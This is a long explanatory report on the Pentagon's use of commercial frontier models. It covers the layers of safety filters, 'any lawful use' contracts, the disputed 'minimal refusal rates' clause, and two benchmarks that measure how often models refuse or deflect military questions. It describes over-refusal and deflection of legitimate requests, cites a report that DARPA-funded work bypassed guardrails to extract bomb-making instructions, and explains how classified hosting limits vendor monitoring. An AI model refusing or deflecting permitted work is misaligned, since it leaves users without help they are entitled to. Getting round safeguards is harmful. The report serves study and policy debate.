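# Military use of commercial frontier models: changing the safety filters, and what follows

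## What are a model's safety filters, and how did commercial models reach the military?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. They power products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. These companies sell mainly to the public and ordinary businesses, and they build their models to refuse some requests. Armed forces now buy the same models. The most visible buyer is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Many of a military analyst's legitimate requests read like the ones the companies taught their models to refuse. The Pentagon has therefore pressed vendors to loosen or remove some of the safeguards, and the vendors have responded in different ways.

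"Safety filters" is a loose name for whatever makes a deployed system decline, block or flag a request. Some are trained into the model, and others are separate programs that run alongside it. A deployment's safety stack is the full set of its technical safeguards.

### One request and the places where it can stop

A request to summarize the weaknesses of an enemy's air-defence system is routine for military staff, but from an anonymous member of the public it could be the start of an attack plan. OpenAI's public chatbot refuses to help plan specific attacks or select targets for strikes, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*. An officer who makes this request is not quite asking for either, so it is hard to predict which safeguard, if any, will block it.

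The **usage policy**, the vendor's written rules on what customers may do with a model, applies before the officer types anything. OpenAI's national-security principles of July 2026, summarised in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, among other things. A policy cannot block a message by itself, but the customer's lawyers use it to tell staff what they may do, and the vendor can suspend an account or end a contract after a breach. Engineers also use it as a guide to what the technical layers should catch. OpenAI's principles do not appear to forbid a summary of air-defence weaknesses, so the request goes ahead.

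Next, the request may go through an **input classifier**, a separate and usually much smaller model that scores text for signs of a particular kind of harm. If the score passes a threshold, the system can block the request or flag it for later attention. A stricter threshold catches more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. Unless the deployment supplies context about the user, the classifier can't tell an air-force intelligence officer from a teenager.

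**Operator instructions** can give the main model some of that context without changing the model itself. The operator is the organisation that builds the model into a product, which could be a Pentagon office or a contractor. It writes text, usually hidden from the user, that the system places before each conversation. That text might explain that the users are military analysts working with authorised material, which makes the model more likely to answer the officer, or it might limit the model to logistics and travel forms, which makes a refusal more likely.

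**Trained refusal** takes effect next, as the model produces its reply. During training, developers reward a model for declining some kinds of request and for helping with others. The resulting tendency is spread across the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so an administrator has no list of banned topics to edit. The officer may get an open refusal. If the request was legitimate for that officer, this is a false refusal (also called "over-refusal" in the literature). Or the officer may get a deflection, such as three paragraphs on how radar works with nothing on its weaknesses. Deflections are arguably worse for a busy staff, since they can pass for answers.

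Trained refusals can also fail to block harmful requests. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Alvaro Velasquez, a programme manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told a defence-industry symposium in October 2023 that work he funded could "completely bypass the safety guardrails" of language models and had got bomb-making instructions out of ChatGPT. The models of 2023 are long out of date, but the example shows why a vendor might want a second check outside the model.

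An **output classifier**, one such check, scores the reply instead of the request and can withhold the reply or cut it off partway. It is useful when a harmless question gets a dangerous answer.

**Review by staff** comes last, sometimes days later. The vendor keeps records of conversations, automated systems flag a few of them, and employees read those and decide whether to warn the customer or close the account. Review happens too late to stop the officer's first request, but it can stop later ones and reveal a pattern that no single message shows. It works only if the vendor's employees can see the records.

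### Permission, behaviour and observation

Company statements and news reports tend to call all of these layers "guardrails", which obscures a distinction that matters a great deal in military use. The contract sets what the customer may do, the safety stack largely determines what the model will do when asked, and what the vendor can observe depends on where the system runs and who holds its records. Changing one of these need not change the others.

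In OpenAI's first deal for the Pentagon's unclassified portal, for example, the Pentagon wanted an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for every purpose the law permits. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing people briefed on the matter, that OpenAI accepted the clause but offered the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with the standard guardrails in place. On those terms, the officer could have had full permission to ask about air defences, and the model could still have refused to answer. Google and xAI, by the same account, had accepted the clause and also removed some model-level restrictions. The three vendors therefore gave roughly the same permission, but their products may have behaved quite differently. These details come from unnamed sources, and none of the companies responded to Albergotti's request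 for comment.

The opposite mismatch is also possible, where a model answers nearly every request but the usage policy forbids some of them. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a statement about a later deal for classified work, OpenAI claimed that other AI labs had reduced or removed their guardrails in national-security deployments and relied mainly on usage policies. The claim deserves some caution because OpenAI named no lab and was defending its own contract. Under such an arrangement, if a user breaks the rules, the model still answers, and the vendor can act only if it finds out.

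This is also why a customer with permission for every lawful use might still ask for changes to the model. The phrase "minimal refusal rates", which Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, brought to light through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, concerns behaviour. (OpenAI denies that it ever agreed to such wording.)

Observation gets the least attention of the three and is the hardest for outsiders to check. OpenAI's statement makes claims about all three. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", within limits that the contract lists. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack. It also says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines (the uses a vendor says it will not support), because the models run in a cloud with classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates. The contract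 excerpts in the statement cover only permission, so readers have only the company's word for the claims about behaviour and observation.

### From a ban to a portal

Until January 2024, OpenAI's rules banned all military use of its models, as well as weapons development. That month the company deleted the military ban. It said, in an explanation printed by The Washington Times, that some national-security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was helping DARPA develop, and that the old wording left unclear whether such work was allowed. OpenAI added that its policy still forbade using its tools to harm people, develop weapons, conduct communications surveillance or destroy property. The Pentagon was hesitant too. In November 2023 its deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, had told reporters that most commercial AI systems were not yet mature enough to meet the government's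 ethical principles, even though the department had found more than 180 possible uses for generative AI.

Google made a similar change in February 2025, when it removed from its published AI principles a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Both revisions changed what company policy allowed without changing what the models had learned to refuse, which is partly why the debate later turned to the models themselves.

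Contracts followed within months. On 16 June 2025 OpenAI launched a government programme, which it presented as a way to cut paperwork and free public servants for their real jobs (OpenAI, 2025). The same day, the Pentagon announced an agreement with the company, worth up to $200 million, for prototypes serving both back-office work and frontline operations (Breaking Defense, 2025). On 14 July the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps instead of answering a single question. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify the missions.

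The $200 million figure is a ceiling. At signing, the department committed just under $2 million to OpenAI, and HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, still lists the agreement's potential value as $1,999,999 after an extension to June 2027. The headline sums are therefore a poor guide to how much the military bought in 2025.

The War Department (2025) gave its personnel mass access to commercial models on 9 December 2025, when it launched GenAI.mil, an internal web portal. The portal's first model was Google's Gemini for Government, and Google Cloud (2025) put the intended audience at 3 million civilian and military personnel. The portal handles controlled unclassified information, which needs protection but is not secret. It is rated Impact Level 5 on the scale the Pentagon uses to match cloud services to the sensitivity of their data. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's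 AI System Options* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff he expected all of them to log in and start using it.

ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal later. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would join, but both models went live only on 31 August, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Claude never joined, because Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, a dispute that is now in the courts. OpenAI's version is called ChatGPT Mil, and the department describes it as "tailored to warfighter needs". It is not clear from the department's announcement whether the tailoring changes the safety filters or only the features and the hosting.

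By then GenAI.mil had drawn more than 1.7 million users, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). Most of the work is clerical or close to it. In the department's favourite example, nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the portal to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend the portal's models for combat. A question about the weaknesses of a real enemy's air defences would often draw on secret intelligence, in which case an officer would have to ask it on a different network.

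### Onto the classified networks

The Pentagon runs separate networks for different levels of secrecy. The Department of Defense's *DISN Connection Process Guide* describes NIPRNet as carrying sensitive but unclassified traffic and SIPRNet as carrying secret traffic. A third network, JWICS, handles top-secret material. NIPRNet connects to the internet. SIPRNet and JWICS are air-gapped, meaning isolated from outside networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, which covers an alleged leak from NIPRNet.

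Claude reached these networks first, inside Maven, a military software system from the contractor Palantir. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work at the end of February 2026. On 1 May the Pentagon announced deals with seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX (which supplies Grok) and the startup Reflection. Oracle became the eighth a few hours later, after early reports such as *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) had given the number as seven. The deals cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems, according to *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026). Some companies were still settling the details, and the Pentagon did not say when the models would be available.

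By September at least two of them were in use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models, and that Maven users had taken to newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael was running the policy he described, and no independent figures exist to check his account against.

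A vendor's usual oversight does not automatically extend to a model in a classified cloud because of how the cloud is physically arranged. Under a Pentagon security requirement republished by STIG Viewer (2025), secret data must stay on dedicated infrastructure in facilities approved for classified processing. The cloud must also be a closed environment that connects only to SIPRNet. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, this applies to processing, storage and the management plane, which administrators use to run and update the service. In an ordinary commercial deployment, a vendor can do that work from its own offices over the internet.

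On the public service, the officer's request and the reply pass through computers that the vendor controls or can reach, so its classifiers can score them, its servers can log them and its staff can read them. On SIPRNet, the same records stay inside the closed network. The request may be secret, because it reveals what the United States knows about an adversary's defences and what it wants to find out. A reviewer would need a security clearance and access to an approved system. An improved classifier would have to enter the network through an approved route, and the old one would keep running until then. This is an inference from how the networks are laid out, and a particular vendor may have negotiated exceptions.

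In its February statement, OpenAI promises classifiers that it runs and updates itself, along with cleared forward-deployed engineers (vendor employees who work inside the customer's organisation) and cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The statement does not explain how updates reach the closed network, which conversations those people can read, or what they may report to colleagues without clearances.

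Vendors may have no part in deploying some models. Michael said in May that the new agreements included open-source suppliers, which he called a new effort for the department. A customer can download an open-weight model's parameters and run or alter the model on its own machines, so the developer sees only what the customer chooses to share.

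## How often do standard models refuse military requests?

A model asked about enemy air defences may answer, refuse or deflect. Two research groups have measured how commercial models respond to military questions, with very different results. In one test, 16 of 31 public models answered fewer than 30% of the questions, while in the other, 15 of 21 models never refused. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers asked and how they asked it, so a buyer can learn only a limited amount from either figure about how a model would behave in military service.

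### Questions that veterans expected models to refuse

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, put 221 questions to 31 public models and three military ones. US Army veterans wrote the questions without AI help, and their main author was a Special Forces veteran of 20 years. The team wanted realistic questions that soldiers would ask fairly often and that current models would probably refuse. Because the questions were chosen partly for being likely to be refused, a 90% refusal rate on them does not mean that a model refuses 90% of what soldiers ask. The team has kept the questions private, so outsiders cannot check whether they are realistic and common.

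To score the replies, a program first searches each one for about 60 words and phrases that often accompany a refusal, such as "I can't" or "my guidelines". If it finds none, the reply counts as an answer. Otherwise, a second AI model, the judge, reads the reply and decides whether the tested model refused, deflected, lacked the necessary information or answered after all. Blank replies form a separate category because they probably come from a filter outside the model.

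The team used the word search because the judge, working alone, marked many full answers as refusals, apparently because the violent content set off its own safety training. However, a vague reply without any of the listed words counts as an answer, so the true deflection rates may be somewhat higher than the published ones. This may not happen often, since the list is broad and includes words like "safe" and "never". Three different judge models agreed with one another in at least 98.6% of cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but all three could make the same mistake, and the team left a proper check against human labels for later.

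Among public models, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, answered the most questions (66.7%), and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano answered the fewest (1.5%). Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, 98.2%. Google's Gemini models answered around 40%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 39.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 46.6%. None of the six OpenAI models answered more than 12.5%, and the newest, GPT-5.2, answered 4.2%. Biddle reported that the Pentagon wanted "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI.

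A single setting can matter as much as the choice of vendor. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the questions when it replied at once, but only 16.6% when it reasoned in writing first. A buyer who tested one mode and deployed the other could misjudge how often the model would answer.

FitzGerald and colleagues work at EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models and stands to gain if armed forces decide that general-purpose ones are unusable. In their paper, they also argue for building military models from the ground up. That is a good reason to read the results carefully, but the company's own model did badly in the test. EdgeRunner had claimed in *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) that its model of that name matched or beat GPT-5 on nearly all of its military tests. On the veterans' questions, the model refused 96.7% of the time, compared with 97.0% for the OpenAI open-weight model EdgeRunner built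 it from.

EdgeRunner had trained its version on 1.6 million records of military material, so a model can apparently learn a lot about military work and still refuse nearly as many requests. The company's other two entries answered more. EdgeRunner Medium, which started from a model by the French company Mistral, answered 63.7%. A version of EdgeRunner 20B that the team had altered to refuse less reached 69.5% but lost some accuracy. Its score was only about three points above that of DeepSeek R1, which nobody had tuned for soldiers.

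The team also built two larger question sets with AI help. For one, three models wrote 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions. Every model in the test answered more of the variations than of the originals, and some answered far more. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 38.0% to 68.7%, and Command R+, from the Canadian company Cohere, went from 17.5% to 69.3%. Scores on the originals and the variations correlate at above 0.9, so the test seems to distinguish more reluctant models from less reluctant ones. The absolute percentages seem much less reliable, because new questions on the same topics raised one model's score by more than 50 points. Perhaps the models that wrote the variations toned them down, though the team did not test this.

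The other synthetic set is weak evidence about false refusals. An OpenAI model generated its 1,047 questions. FitzGerald and colleagues describe them as legitimate queries, yet according to the prompt they print, they asked the model for requests that an aligned assistant "should *refuse*", including attempts to get classified details. A model may be right to refuse such a request even when it comes from a soldier. Some of the questions also have no answer, such as one that asks for the known weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic-warfare equipment without naming a carrier.

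### Multiple-choice questions on the rules of war

Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, gave their models something closer to a law exam. The team, at Virginia Tech and with part of its funding from the US Navy's research office, took rules from the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, a Marine Corps text on rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. Claude, GPT and Gemini models turned the rules into 519 multiple-choice questions in 12 categories, and people checked the results against the sources. In one question, a unit has found a valuable target, but an attack would probably kill 15 civilians. The model has to choose which of three statements gives the main legal constraint. (The correct one is that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and that the unit must take feasible precautions.)

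The team's main measure of refusal is the false refusal rate, defined as the percentage of valid questions for which a model declines to choose an option because a safety filter has activated. But in practice, any reply that does not map to A, B or C counts as a refusal, even if the model only rambled or got the format wrong.

Six models refused at least one question:

- Qwen 3 Next 80B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused nine (1.7%).
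- DeepSeek R1 refused seven (1.3%).
- Meta's Llama 3 8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused six each (1.1%).
- Claude 3.5 Haiku refused three (0.6%).
- Llama 4 17B refused two (0.4%).

That makes 33 refusals in almost 10,900 replies, or 0.3%. With numbers this small, a handful of formatting errors could change the ranking.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused questions about weapons control status, the orders that determine when troops may open fire. Johns and colleagues think that terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" trigger filters with zero tolerance for violence. Qwen refused questions on the law of neutrality, which the team attributes to political sensitivity about borders and sovereignty. The team writes that DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories, but its table shows only seven refused questions.

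The explanation about trigger words is plausible but untested. It comes from reading the failed questions, and the team does not report replacing "engage" with a milder word and asking again. A zero-tolerance filter should also have stopped more than three of the 519 questions in an exam about the use of force. The reviewers had screened the questions to avoid violent content so that keywords would not cause refusals. If keywords do cause refusals, the exam understates how often a model would refuse the rougher language of real military work.

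Many of the models were already old when the team presented its results in May 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B all date from 2024 or earlier. The team also favoured small models, which can run on equipment in the field, so it tested few of the large models the Pentagon has been buying.

Wrong answers were a bigger problem than refusals in this test. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 had the best average accuracy, 95.4%, but still got about one question in twenty wrong, which is more often than any model refused. An officer can see a refusal but may not notice a wrong statement of the rules of engagement.

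### Why the two tests disagree

The table compares DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 Mini, which took both tests, with some other models. The last column shows results from the exam of Johns and colleagues, and the other results come from the veterans' questions of FitzGerald and colleagues. The first four percentages in each row add up to 100, apart from rounding.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank or lacked information | Refused in the multiple-choice exam |
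|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 13.4% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.9% | not tested |
| Command R+ | 17.5% | 80.8% | 1.7% | 0.0% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7% | 69.7% | 21.3% | 0.3% | not tested |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.5% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 Mini refused nearly all of the veterans' questions but none of the exam questions, on which it scored 94.3%, so military subject matter alone can't explain its refusals. One likely reason for the difference is the format. A multiple-choice answer such as "B" contains no instructions, while a free-form reply to an operational question may contain details that the model was trained to withhold. The content also differs, since the exam asks what the rules permit and the veterans asked about things soldiers want help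 with. In addition, FitzGerald's team chose questions that were likely to provoke refusals, while Johns's team tried to remove anything that might provoke them by accident. Because the tests differ in all these ways at once, the results don't show how much each difference contributes. Asking the same questions in both formats would help isolate the effect of format, but neither team reports having done it.

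The table also shows why a refusal rate is a poor measure by itself. MiniMax M2, a Chinese model, refused less often than Command R+ but answered only half as many questions, because it deflected much more often. A vendor could meet a refusal target by training its model to deflect, without helping the officer. The answer rate is more informative for a user, provided somebody also checks whether the answers are right. The multiple-choice exam groups deflections with refusals, as replies that fail to pick a letter.

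### What Anthropic reports about newer models

Neither test includes a model released in 2026. Anthropic measures a version of the same problem, over-refusal, in its system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests. In its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic put the over-refusal rate at 0.08%. Its figure for Claude Opus 4.5, which refused 45.1% of the veterans' questions, was 0.23%.

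The near-zero refusal rate on Anthropic's benign test and the very high rate among soldiers can both be right. The test uses requests that are clearly harmless, presumably no matter who sends them, whereas many military requests, like the officer's, are legitimate only because of who sends them.

The same caution applies to what Anthropic has published about its 2026 models, where any trend in refusals depends on the subject of the request. In June, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber-related coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also over-refused more. In July, it said Claude Opus 5 had "among the lowest over-refusal rates on benign requests of any recent model".

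Refusals can depend heavily on the safeguards around a model, as the September models show. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model "rarely over-refused" harmless requests on sensitive topics, but the company ran that test without the finished product's additional safeguards. In Fable 5.1, the public version, classifiers still block some harmless cybersecurity work, and they trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. For example, they block attempts to find vulnerabilities in compiled programs because attackers do this more often than defenders. Anthropic accepts that some people do this for innocent reasons, and a military cyber unit could easily have a legitimate reason too.

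On most interfaces, when Fable's classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead. A benchmark that counts refusals would probably record the reply as an answer, and none of the categories in the table would show that it came from a less capable model.

### From a benchmark to a failure in service

The veterans' test does not establish that commercial models fail soldiers most of the time, partly because soldiers may use different models from those the researchers tested. FitzGerald and colleagues accessed most of the models they tested through ordinary commercial services, whereas the Gemini on GenAI.mil is a government edition. Vincent described early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models in September 2026. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon's ChatGPT went live after months of security testing, which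 is different from testing how often it refuses. Neither benchmark covers these government editions.

It is also unclear how far the government editions differ. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, which relies on Reuters reporting from February 2026, states that OpenAI's deal for the portal lifted many of the usual usage restrictions but left some safeguards in place. However, "usage restrictions" may only mean rules in a contract. Albergotti's sources said OpenAI was offering its standard guardrails, in which case the portal's ChatGPT might refuse about as often as the public one.

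Context about the user could also reduce refusals. Neither team describes testing operator instructions that identified users as military staff with a legitimate purpose, which is the obvious first thing for a Pentagon office to try. Some failures may also come from outside the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a blank reply to 12.8% of the veterans' questions, and FitzGerald and colleagues suspect the cause was filters that a military deployment could remove fairly easily.

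The overall refusal rate also depends on the mix of work. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 50 on a portal resembles the veterans' questions, and that the model refuses 95% of those and answers everything else. It would then refuse about 2% of all requests. On GenAI.mil, where most of the work is close to clerical, the average user might hardly notice. But a targeting cell or a special-operations planner could have hard questions all day, and the portal's low average would not show how often they were refused.

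Users' comments to reporters loosely fit this picture. Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors told Reuters in the spring of 2026 that they were reluctant to give up Anthropic's tools, which they considered better than the alternatives, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. Yet the public Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed to answer more than half of the veterans' questions. Perhaps the version these people used refused less, their work rarely involved the hard cases, or they valued good answers enough to put up with the refusals. The sources are unnamed and nobody surveyed users systematically, so this is at most a hint. Most of the current and former defence personnel DefenseScoop interviewed about the portal's launch were unsure how far to trust it, including with their data.

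The argument that false refusals are a real problem rests on the veterans' judgment that soldiers commonly ask such questions, and on an argument about when refusals happen. Johns and colleagues point out that refusals tend to fall on high-stakes matters, such as when troops may fire or how to treat detainees, and leave a person to proceed without the help the system was supposed to give. That seems right, and it makes the Pentagon's interest in fewer refusals understandable. But neither team watched soldiers at work, timed a delay or counted tasks that failed because a model refused. Usage records from GenAI.mil and the classified networks could show how often that happens, if the Pentagon or its vendors published a count.

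## What have defence customers asked for, and what have vendors agreed to?

In public, Pentagon officials complain less about refusals than about who decides what the military may do with a model. Their main demand is for contracts that allow any lawful use. A second demand concerns the safety filters themselves, and is publicly known only from a lawsuit and a leak. Vendors have responded differently to the two demands, and much of what they agreed to is still secret.

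### The order for "any lawful use"

Hegseth made the first demand official in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary in charge of acquisition until 8 July, 180 days later, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) took this to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard that the department applies to force in general.

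Hegseth's order concerns which uses are permitted, and does not tell vendors to retrain their models or switch off their classifiers. His ban on ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses" comes closer to addressing how the models behave. Refusing to plan an air strike is not obviously ideological tuning, but an official who wanted fewer refusals might argue that it is.

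In October 2026 the department sent its buyers contract templates for that ban, which let them ask vendors about safeguards and content moderation. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, vendors would have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output. The White House memo behind the templates does not apply to national-security systems, as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reports, so the templates may never be used in contracts for the classified networks.

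Two other parts of Hegseth's strategy could affect the filters indirectly. He wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and calls this a "primary procurement criterion". A vendor that adjusts its filters for the military might have to redo and retest the adjustment for each new model within that time. He also ordered a "Barrier Removal Board" to meet monthly, with the power to waive requirements not set by statute, and listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". He reasons that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model behaves as people intend.

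President Trump has since given vendors another reason to comply. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, his national-security memorandum NSPM-11 tells the heads of defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies.

### The Pentagon's complaint about vendors' limits

Emil Michael has made the strongest public case for the demand. He took over the Pentagon's AI portfolio in August 2025 and read the existing contracts. He told the online publication Pirate Wires that he found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including a ban on using Anthropic's AI to plan strikes with weapons such as missiles or bombs.

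In March 2026 Michael described dozens of restrictions in agreements covering the commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America, Stone reported for Reuters. He said that if an operator broke the terms, the model could theoretically "just stop in the middle of an operation". He did not name the vendor, but Claude was the only model on the department's classified systems at the time of his review.

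A commander who builds a plan around software needs to know that it will still work on the day. A company that interprets its own terms and can cut off service under them has some power over a military operation, although no voter chose it and nobody in the chain of command can overrule it. Michael says that Congress sets the limits, and that no single company should add policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". Breaking Defense reported that he thinks the government's existing safeguards should be enough.

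Some critics of the AI companies share part of this worry. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Biddle that it was "a worrying development" for private corporations to make decisions in war, including those about guardrails, that are "ultimately state obligations". But she also objects to models with few safeguards, so she does not side with Michael.

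Stone's report gives no actual case of a model stopping mid-operation, though. Breaking a contract does not by itself stop a model. The vendor has to suspend the service, or a filter has to block the request. An any-lawful-use clause removes most of the vendor's grounds for suspension, but it does not prevent a filter from blocking a request. To be sure that a model would not refuse halfway through an operation, the Pentagon would also need changes to the filters, or at least good evidence of how they behave.

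Anthropic's restrictions also do not seem to have prevented much. Stone noted reports that Claude had helped plan the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. US Central Command later used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Without the text of the terms, outsiders cannot tell whether they allowed this work, Anthropic had agreed to exceptions, or users ignored them.

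It is unclear which contract Michael meant. He blames Biden administration officials for signing it, but Anthropic's $200 million agreement dates from July 2025, six months into Trump's second term. The 25 pages may come from an earlier agreement, or the two agreements may share some terms.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The second demand, for models that refuse less, became public almost by accident. The Pentagon made its 2025 deals with the AI companies through other transaction agreements, which are awards that fall outside ordinary procurement rules. Poulson, whose newsletter covers such deals, explains that the government does not have to list them on its public spending website. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted.

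A version of OpenAI's agreement numbered P00003 expands the 2025 prototype deal. It requires OpenAI to deliver, among other things, "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". It defines mission models as OpenAI models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI had already offered custom models for national security on "a limited basis" when it launched its government programme in June 2025 (The American Bazaar, 2025), but the promise about refusals was new.

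On 6 February 2026 OpenAI and the government signed a separate form, which indicates that the company agreed that day to the contents of P00003. On 27 February they signed a further version, which extended the agreement to classified networks. That version has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out all the text under the heading.

The dispute started after the Pentagon released these papers. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts and had told the Pentagon to leave out drafts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. When Biddle asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation because the department needed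 more time to investigate.

Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to Michael, then suggested that the document might be a draft. He said he was unsure exactly what it was or why the department had released it. He promised a full explanation, then stopped answering. Days later the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

OpenAI's account is more definite. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the Pentagon had proposed the wording and had agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said the phrase does not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

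It is well established that the Pentagon asked for minimal refusal rates. All sides' statements are consistent with this, and OpenAI confirmed it outright in its denial. It is still unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed. The signed form is the best evidence that it did, but the later denials are evidence against this. The form and the denials could both be accurate if P00003 went through several drafts under the same number and the Pentagon's records staff released the wrong one. The final text of P00003 would probably settle the matter, but Biddle could not get it from either party.

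The two denials also differ in scope. Bliss's statement covers only active contracts, so it would be true even if an earlier version had contained the phrase and a later one had replaced it. Evans said that OpenAI had "never agreed" to such language, which leaves no room for that. (The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, a reason to prefer the documents it quotes to its commentary on them.)

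Neither denial rules out the mission models themselves. The heading is still in the 27 February version, so OpenAI apparently still had to deliver some kind of testing or refinement. The hidden text might define the models in milder words, omit any mention of refusals, or repeat the old definition. Vincent's September report of "military-tuned" models shows that some tailoring was under way, but it does not link that work to this clause.

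Even if OpenAI had accepted the sentence, a reader could learn little from it about how the product behaves. It gives no number or baseline, does not list the requests the model should answer, and does not separate false refusals from refusals that are right even for a soldier. Khlaaf reads the phrase as "little or no safeguards", which is possible, but the drafter may have wanted only to spare cleared analysts the refusals that a member of the public would get.

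OpenAI's public promises might also allow it to train a model to refuse fewer military questions, if it kept the model's classifiers running. In its February statement on the classified deal, OpenAI said it was "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards" for better performance on national-security work, and that it would not supply models with the "guardrails off" or without safety training.

### How the vendors' terms compare

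The public information about each vendor's terms comes from a different kind of source. OpenAI published clauses that it selected itself. The Information reported Google's terms, citing one unnamed person. Reuters summarised that article in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, but could not verify the terms. A source confirmed to Axios that Google had accepted "all lawful use", but Axios relied on The Information for the duty to adjust filters (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*). *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives the terms for several other vendors in one sentence.

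| Vendor and deal | Who controls the filters | Uses excluded | How binding the wording is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, classified work, February 2026 | OpenAI claims "full discretion" | Domestic surveillance of Americans; independently directing autonomous weapons; high-stakes decisions that need human approval | "Will not" and "shall not", but the last two limits apply only where other rules require a human | Clauses and claims published by OpenAI |
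| Google, classified work, April 2026 | Google must help adjust them at the government's request | Domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, without "appropriate" human oversight | "Should not", with no right of veto | One unnamed source, via The Jerusalem Post |
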